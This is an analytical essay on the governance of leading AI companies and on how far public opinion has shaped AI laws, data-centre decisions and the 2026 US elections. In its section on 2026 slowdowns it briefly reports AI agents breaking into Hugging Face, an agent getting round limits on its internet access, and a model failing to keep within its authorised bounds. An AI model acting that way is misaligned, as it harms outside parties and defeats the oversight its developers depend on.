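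Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares this with the special shares that keep Zuckerberg and Musk in charge of their companies. At Anthropic, though, no one person has control. Each founder gets one vote on how to use the Class F share, so it normally takes four of the seven to direct it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The arrangement starts to wind down if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days. The founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, or roughly an eighth of the company.

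The trust is the main formal check on the founders. It can't dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), but the directors it chooses could. In October 2026, however, the trust's directors were not a majority. One of its four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive's vote breaking any tie. For several months, therefore, Amodei and two colleagues could have outvoted all the trust's appointees, unless he had a conflict of interest.

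Shareholders may also be able to override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a safeguard that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers, with the required majority growing over time. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trustees. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its choices of director fit that description. The directors it chose include Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and the head of the drug company Novartis, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

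OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and a non-profit still formally controls it. In December 2024 the company proposed a structure in which the non-profit would own shares but no longer control the business. Former employees and charities objected, as did Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the change in court. In May 2025 OpenAI backed down and said the non-profit would stay in control.

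Under the restructuring that the two attorneys general accepted in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. The business became a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic already was, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

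On paper, this gives a charity more power over OpenAI than any investor has. But almost the same people sat on both boards at the time, so the Foundation was largely supervising itself. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO* (2026) calls the company "technically" under non-profit control. One critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public.

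At other companies, founders hold power more simply, through shareholder votes. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026, and SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. He controls 85% of its votes, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* reports that he is also chairman and chief executive, and that the company's rules push shareholders' legal claims into private arbitration. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin had just over half at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had failed.

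In China, company records from early 2025 showed that Liang Wenfeng owned about 84% of DeepSeek, which he founded. But the government can overrule a founder at short notice. In November 2020, regulators stopped the listing of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, two days before trading was due to begin.

| Developer | Who can choose most of the board | Main sources of money and computing power |
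|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, whose directors largely overlapped with the company's in 2025 | Private investors; cloud companies, including Microsoft |
| Anthropic | Trustees who pick their own successors | Public and private investors; Amazon, Google and other cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin | Alphabet's profits and data centres |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Meta's profits and data centres |
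| xAI | Musk | SpaceX's satellite business and share sales; its own data centres |
| DeepSeek | Liang | At first, his hedge fund, High-Flyer; Nvidia chips, which US export rules restrict |

### Who pays for the computers

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its listing and another $26 billion from six chip and technology companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It has also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than four times its revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic held $132 billion before the listing, so it could afford to stop releasing new models for several months. A pause of several years would be much harder because the payments would continue. In October, when the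 commitments stood at $518 billion, Anthropic would have had to pay about 80% of them even if it left the computers idle, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, which drew on Reuters.

Many of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders, and some are its rivals. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through their cloud platforms. Anthropic also rents computers for $1.25 billion a month, or $45 billion over three years, from SpaceX, which owns its direct competitor xAI. In late 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

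The suppliers that own stakes in Anthropic have little say in shareholder votes, but they can still influence the company by raising prices when a contract ends or giving scarce chips to someone else. They also have reason to be careful, since hurting Anthropic would reduce the value of their own stakes.

OpenAI's investors have a different kind of leverage, because the company will need their money again. The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and expects to spend roughly as much on computing for research alone by 2028. Investors in the next round can ask for something in return. The US government could be one of them. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that in June the company was discussing a government stake.

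### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors learned that their formal power gave them little actual control. The non-profit's board had six members. No investor had a seat, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six board members dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft found out only minutes before the public did.

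Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. The talks failed, and on Sunday night the directors hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

On Monday Microsoft said that Altman and Brockman would join it to run a new research group, and that their colleagues could come too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed it. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission.

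The board agreed to Altman's return late on Tuesday. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats, and the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on with two new directors.

The directors had a legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff, and Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. Many employees were loyal to Altman. They also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The staff and the investors both wanted Altman back, and together they defeated the directors, whose job was to put the mission ahead of profit.

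A law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board blamed a breakdown in trust, and said that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, even the people with formal control of OpenAI had no say in that release.

Anthropic's trust could face a similar revolt. The founders can't vote out the directors the trust appoints, but if those directors dismissed Amodei, the company's charter couldn't stop the engineers from leaving.

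### Who decided to slow down in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise and adopted a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Under the earlier rules, the chief executive and a safety officer could propose such changes and the board could approve them after consulting the trust, so fewer than twenty people needed to be involved. Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time that stopping alone would help nobody while rivals carried on.

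OpenAI, by contrast, slowed down, but only after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. It then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent got round the limits on its internet access, and the company announced a broader pause. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters.

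These pauses show that executives can put safety ahead of a launch even when investors are waiting for a return. No law or shareholder vote forced them to pause, and nobody outside OpenAI could make the company continue a pause that its executives had decided to end.

AI company employees had meanwhile raised the question of speed in an open letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title, "We Must Pace the Frontier", though the timing doesn't show that the letter changed his mind. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The companies would have to spend that time on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

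Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though he has enough votes to slow xAI down on his own. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

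Anthropic's message to investors was more cautious than the essay. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will not slow down alone, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its research. Yet on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and said the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The two positions are compatible if he meant that Anthropic would hold back a model it thought was dangerous, but not one it thought was merely early. However, Anthropic withdrew a similar promise in February, so investors and the public know that it could withdraw this one.

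Even if the chief executives all wanted to slow down, they might need the government's permission to agree to do so, because competitors who jointly limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law.

### What the companies asked the public

Altman wrote in June 2026 that AI should be widely distributed and that a handful of companies or governments should not control it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). One of his goals is to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", but having one would not give people a say in whether OpenAI should build a stronger one.

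OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the public more directly. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in "democratic inputs" to AI, and nearly a thousand teams applied. The winners tested methods such as online discussions designed to find statements that opposing groups agree on. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding. In 2025 it asked about a thousand people around the world to judge its models' answers and compared their views with its written rules for the models. It then changed some of the rules and decided which suggestions to reject.

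Anthropic went further in one respect by training a model on what people said. For its Collective Constitutional AI project, also in 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited about 1,000 Americans, who voted on rules for an AI system's behaviour and could add their own. Researchers discarded irrelevant statements, merged similar ones and turned those with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list.

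Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful, but the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. The experiment showed that a company can put public preferences into a model without making it worse, but it had little effect on Anthropic's products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, about respecting disability rights.

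Neither company asked its participants how fast to develop AI, whether to build superintelligence or who should sit on the board. A participant who distrusted the whole enterprise could help decide how a chatbot should behave but had no way to call for development to stop.

### How small the group is

Anthropic has seven founders, five trustees and seven directors if every seat is filled. Two of the directors are also founders, so the total is about seventeen people. OpenAI has roughly ten directors. Adding Musk, Zuckerberg, Page, Brin and Liang brings the number of people with formal control of six leading developers to a little over thirty. Aschenbrenner thought a few hundred people understood what was coming, but most of them had no vote on any board.

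The number of people with influence is larger. A few hundred engineers can defeat a board if they are willing to leave together, and a cloud company can block an ambitious plan. Most ordinary investors have much less power than the argument about disbelief suggests. They can sell their shares or refuse to buy more, but at Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX they can't win a shareholder vote against the founders.

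Outsiders do constrain the group. The attorneys general helped keep OpenAI under its non-profit, using powers over charities that long predate the company. The Pentagon, a large customer, clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models. Courts have had less effect so far. Musk's attempt to undo OpenAI's restructuring failed because he sued too late. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. State laws and a voluntary White House accord add some duties.

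Public disbelief explains little of this structure. SpaceX and Anthropic listed their shares in a year when most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, and the founders kept control because company law lets them sell shares with few or no votes. Someone who became certain that machine intelligence would arrive next year could buy Anthropic shares but couldn't outvote its founders. They might have more influence as a voter in California or Delaware, where the attorneys general who bargained with OpenAI are elected.

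## Whether public opinion has changed laws and government decisions

Californians elect the attorney general who bargained with OpenAI and the legislators who have twice passed bills on AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill in September 2024 and signed the second, which was very different, a year later. Pew found no rise in public concern between its 2024 and 2025 surveys, so growing concern can't explain why he signed the second bill after vetoing the first.

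### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The first, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and follow it, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down. The attorney general could have sued them if a model caused a disaster.

Polls on the bill contradicted each other, so Newsom could have cited public opinion whether he signed or vetoed it. Support rose from 59% to 70% across three surveys of Californians that the AI Policy Institute ran in July and August 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, warned respondents in its question about lost jobs and heavy fines for small start-ups, and found 28% in favour and 46% against.

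Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as did many venture capital investors and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Musk supported it. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, so it would miss small models put to dangerous uses and give the public false confidence. His argument is a serious one, but outsiders can't tell how much it influenced his decision compared with the lobbying.

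Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on a report by experts Newsom had asked for advice. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't require outside audits. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead. Public opinion may explain why Newsom wanted to sign some AI safety law, but the companies' objections to SB 1047 better explain what SB 53 left out.

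### New York's RAISE Act and the meaning of company support

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It forbade companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with wording close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must still report serious incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result but kept asking for a federal law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

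It is hard to tell why a company supports a law. It may think the law is good, it may be getting something in return, or it may have decided that fighting a popular law would look bad. In that last case, public opinion is having an effect through the company. Leading companies backed California's SB 813 in 2026. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in court. A company might support a scheme like that mainly for the protection, whatever voters thought of it.

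### The Senate vote on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and investors lobbied for the moratorium, though Amodei argued against it. Polls commissioned by groups that opposed it, such as the children's charity Common Sense Media, found that most voters opposed it too.

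On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the public's victory over the industry. A compromise between two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, had collapsed the day before, and Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, then voted to remove it. Seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of forty state attorneys general, who had their own powers to defend, had objected to the moratorium. Few voters are likely to have followed one clause of a huge budget bill. Pressure from state officials explains the vote better than the polls do, although the polls gave senators no reason to resist it.

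Supporters of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, kept trying. Republican leaders looked for a way to attach it to the annual defence bill in late 2025, but gave up. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, had found about three times as many voters against pre-emption as for it. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since a president can't repeal them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override many state AI laws. Political committees on both sides were still fighting over the question in November, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

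### Europe's delay

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its strictest rules were due to apply from August 2026 and cover "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. In a Eurobarometer survey published in 2025, 84% of Europeans said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency. That summer, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause.

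In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, arguing that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The change came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review. It moved the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The companies got most of what they had asked for, but the missing standards would have been a problem even without the chief executives' letter.

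The same law also bans AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. At the start of 2026, users of Grok, Musk's chatbot, had filled X with sexualised pictures of real women and some children. European legislators postponed a complicated set of rules that few voters could describe, but quickly banned a practice that had just appalled voters. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts both the delay and the ban, while Schubert's theory that people react once they see the danger predicts only the ban.

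### Who wrote the White House accord

On 14 September 2026, when most Americans were telling pollsters that slowing AI down would be good, Trump dismissed worries about AI as a hoax. On 29 September, he held a lunch for technology executives and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord asks companies to keep strong internal controls, admit outside auditors and have a committee review the auditors' findings. It creates no legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

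*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea for the pledge to Mark Zuckerberg, who had sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. According to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg talked to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Huang gathered support. Five people told Politico much the same, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also shaped the text. All these sources were anonymous, but two newsrooms reached matching accounts. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company signed the pledge.

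In August, before the accord, Zuckerberg told Trump by telephone that he opposed a stronger measure, an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA, according to *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese article that draws on Politico. FINRA is the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers. The accord does allow that government regulation may be needed later, as NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) notes.

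Public opinion could still have helped bring about the accord. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and Trump, who had called the danger a hoax, could now point to the accord when speaking to worried voters. But several chief executives were also publicly asking for more oversight that month, and they could reach him directly. The accord's contents are easier to explain than its timing, because the first draft was written by a man whose company it would bind.

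### Data centres

Local officials have repeatedly sided with residents who oppose the enormous data centres that AI companies need. People who live near a data centre can see and hear it, and many blame it for their electricity bills. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large project after residents packed its meetings. In December the council of Chandler, Arizona, rejected another 7–0, although former US senator Kyrsten Sinema had lobbied for it.

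In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed having a data centre built in their community, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), an article by the survey's researchers. Majorities of Democrats (76%), independents (67%) and Republicans (52%) were opposed. When asked for reasons, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers. People can complain to their councillor about a data centre's noise without having an opinion about machine intelligence.

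In November voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres, by the researchers' count. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions. Both totals are rough, and the first includes a Kansas measure about battery storage. Ballot measures show what voters do when they can make the law themselves, not whether officials respond to public opinion. The councils' votes are better evidence that officials do respond. So is the fact that many Republican candidates backed away from unrestricted construction as the election approached, even though Trump kept praising it.

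This is the clearest case of public opinion beating powerful companies, but it gave people control over where data centers are built, which is much less than control over AI. A company that Tucson turns away can build in the next county and train the same model there.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June 2026. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal regulation, spent $8 million against him. Its main backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules and has money from Amodei, spent $15 million supporting Bores.

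His side had nearly twice as much of the AI money, though newspapers often presented his defeat as the industry overwhelming a critic. Leading the Future also lost considerable support because of the win. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped plans to give a second $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among its funders, said he would not donate again.

Over the whole election the two networks spent similar amounts, on NDTV Profit's figures:

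| Network | Spending | Candidates for Congress backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First (stricter rules) | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| Leading the Future (lighter rules) | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 (85%), with two races not yet called |

The second network's success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats and would likely have won without its spending.

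*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI was and were avoiding attention. Leading the Future said its money did more in primaries, where candidates are less well known and still forming their views on AI. Both explanations could be true. In a safe seat the primary is the only real contest, so a popular industry might well have spent its money the same way.

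In one late exception, committees linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into the campaign of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races in which crypto or AI committees had spent money and that had a result by the morning after the election. The committees' side lost nine of them. About two-thirds of the $250 million in her title came from Fairshake, a crypto committee, so her tally is better evidence about crypto than about AI.

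Campaign spending did not always win a candidate's agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he publicly supported the kind of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

### How much AI mattered to voters

Democrats won both houses of Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how some had made technology companies a target. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio campaigned on unease about data centres, and both beat Republican incumbents. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won a House seat after making the law central to his campaign. Wiener will also join the House.

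But Democrats won all over the country that night, including in places where nobody had talked about AI, and voters had a more obvious grievance, the economy. In a survey of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about four in ten called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that about six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society than help it. Only about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, while nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major one.

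A quarter is far more than the tiny share who name AI when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem. But the AP's respondents could call any number of issues crucial, and voters asked directly about AI may feel that it ought to matter. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

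Two studies looked for a link between the data-centre issue and the election result. In the August survey, 48% of those who opposed local data centres planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Party loyalty explains part of that lead, because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres. The researchers still found a link between opposition and voting plans after they allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. However, some people may have turned against data centres because candidates they already liked were attacking the centres. The survey also recorded people's voting plans in August, which did not always match how they voted in November.

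The other study, an exit poll by Hart Research, found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, the advocacy group that publicised the poll, wants politicians to think the issue wins elections. A party can also lead on an issue that changes hardly anyone's vote.

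Politicians may act on their own reading of the election results, whether or not AI decided any of the races. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told reporters that members of Congress would fear being on the wrong side of voters more than the industry's spending. If he is right, that fear will affect how they vote on AI bills.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

The most radical proposal in Congress came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who leads the House's progressive Democrats. Cappelletti (2026) described the bill on 23 September in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also halt work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence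 had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to release such a model. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

Under the bill described in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years, and companies could forfeit assets. The bill was still in committee in early November and will lapse when the current Congress ends. In a December speech, Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and said he would reintroduce the bill in January (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*).

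In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, far more voters chose mandatory safety standards than a temporary ban, so Congress is not clearly defying the public by leaving this bill alone. Standards would be a better test of whether the new Democratic majorities respond to public opinion. But even standards would be hard to pass, since most laws need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump could veto whatever passes. A determined minority can stop a popular law without changing voters' minds, which makes lobbying against a bill much easier than lobbying for one.

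### Which pattern holds

The table leaves out bills that never reached a vote.

| Decision | What polls suggested | Where AI companies stood | Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Support, except in the opponents' poll | Most against | Vetoed | Company opposition and Newsom's own doubts |
| Senate vote on state AI laws, 2025 | Against the moratorium | Many for it | Moratorium removed, 99–1 | State officials defending their powers |
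| SB 53, 2025 | Support for regulation in general | Divided; Anthropic for | Signed | A milder bill |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Support for regulation in general | OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the final text | Signed after cuts | A milder bill |
| EU high-risk rules, 2026 | Support for careful management | Many businesses wanted a delay | Postponed | Business pressure and missing standards |
| White House accord, 2026 | Support for slowing AI and for safety | Six signed | Voluntary promises | Company drafting |
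| Local data centres, 2025–2026 | Clear opposition | For building | Many refusals and restrictions | Local opinion |

Companies got a result they wanted, or that some leading developers at least accepted, in five of the seven cases. The public got roughly what it told pollsters it wanted in four. SB 53 and the RAISE Act belong to both groups, so we can't tell from them whose wishes counted. The veto, the European delay and the accord favoured only the companies, and the Senate vote and the data centre cases favoured only the public.

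The public's two successes were on yes-or-no questions, whether states may keep their laws and whether a town wants a data centre. In both cases, elected officials also had their own reasons to side with voters. Companies did better when the question was how to audit a model or how large a fine should be. This pattern fits quiet politics well. It fits the starkest reading of Gilens and Page less well, because residents of Tucson and Chandler beat some very well-funded opponents, though Gilens and Page studied only federal policy.

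Seven cases are too few to establish any of this. If company support made no difference and each result were a coin toss, the companies would still get the result they wanted in at least five of seven cases about 23% of the time. Opinion also favoured stricter control in nearly every case, so it can't explain why the results differed. To learn whether opinion matters, researchers would need some places where most people opposed regulation.

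The well-known bills are also a poor sample. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and most failed without anyone commissioning a poll on them. The well-known bills aren't independent of each other either, since New York copied much of SB 53. Anyone adding other state bills, such as Illinois' SB 315, would have to check how much of the text and lobbying came from elsewhere. Legislators also soften bills to win companies' support, so that support may be a result of a bill's good prospects as much as a cause of them.

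Data centres would allow a better test, because hundreds of councils have faced much the same decision. If councillors within a few months of an election refused more projects than those with years left to serve, fear of voters would be the most likely reason.
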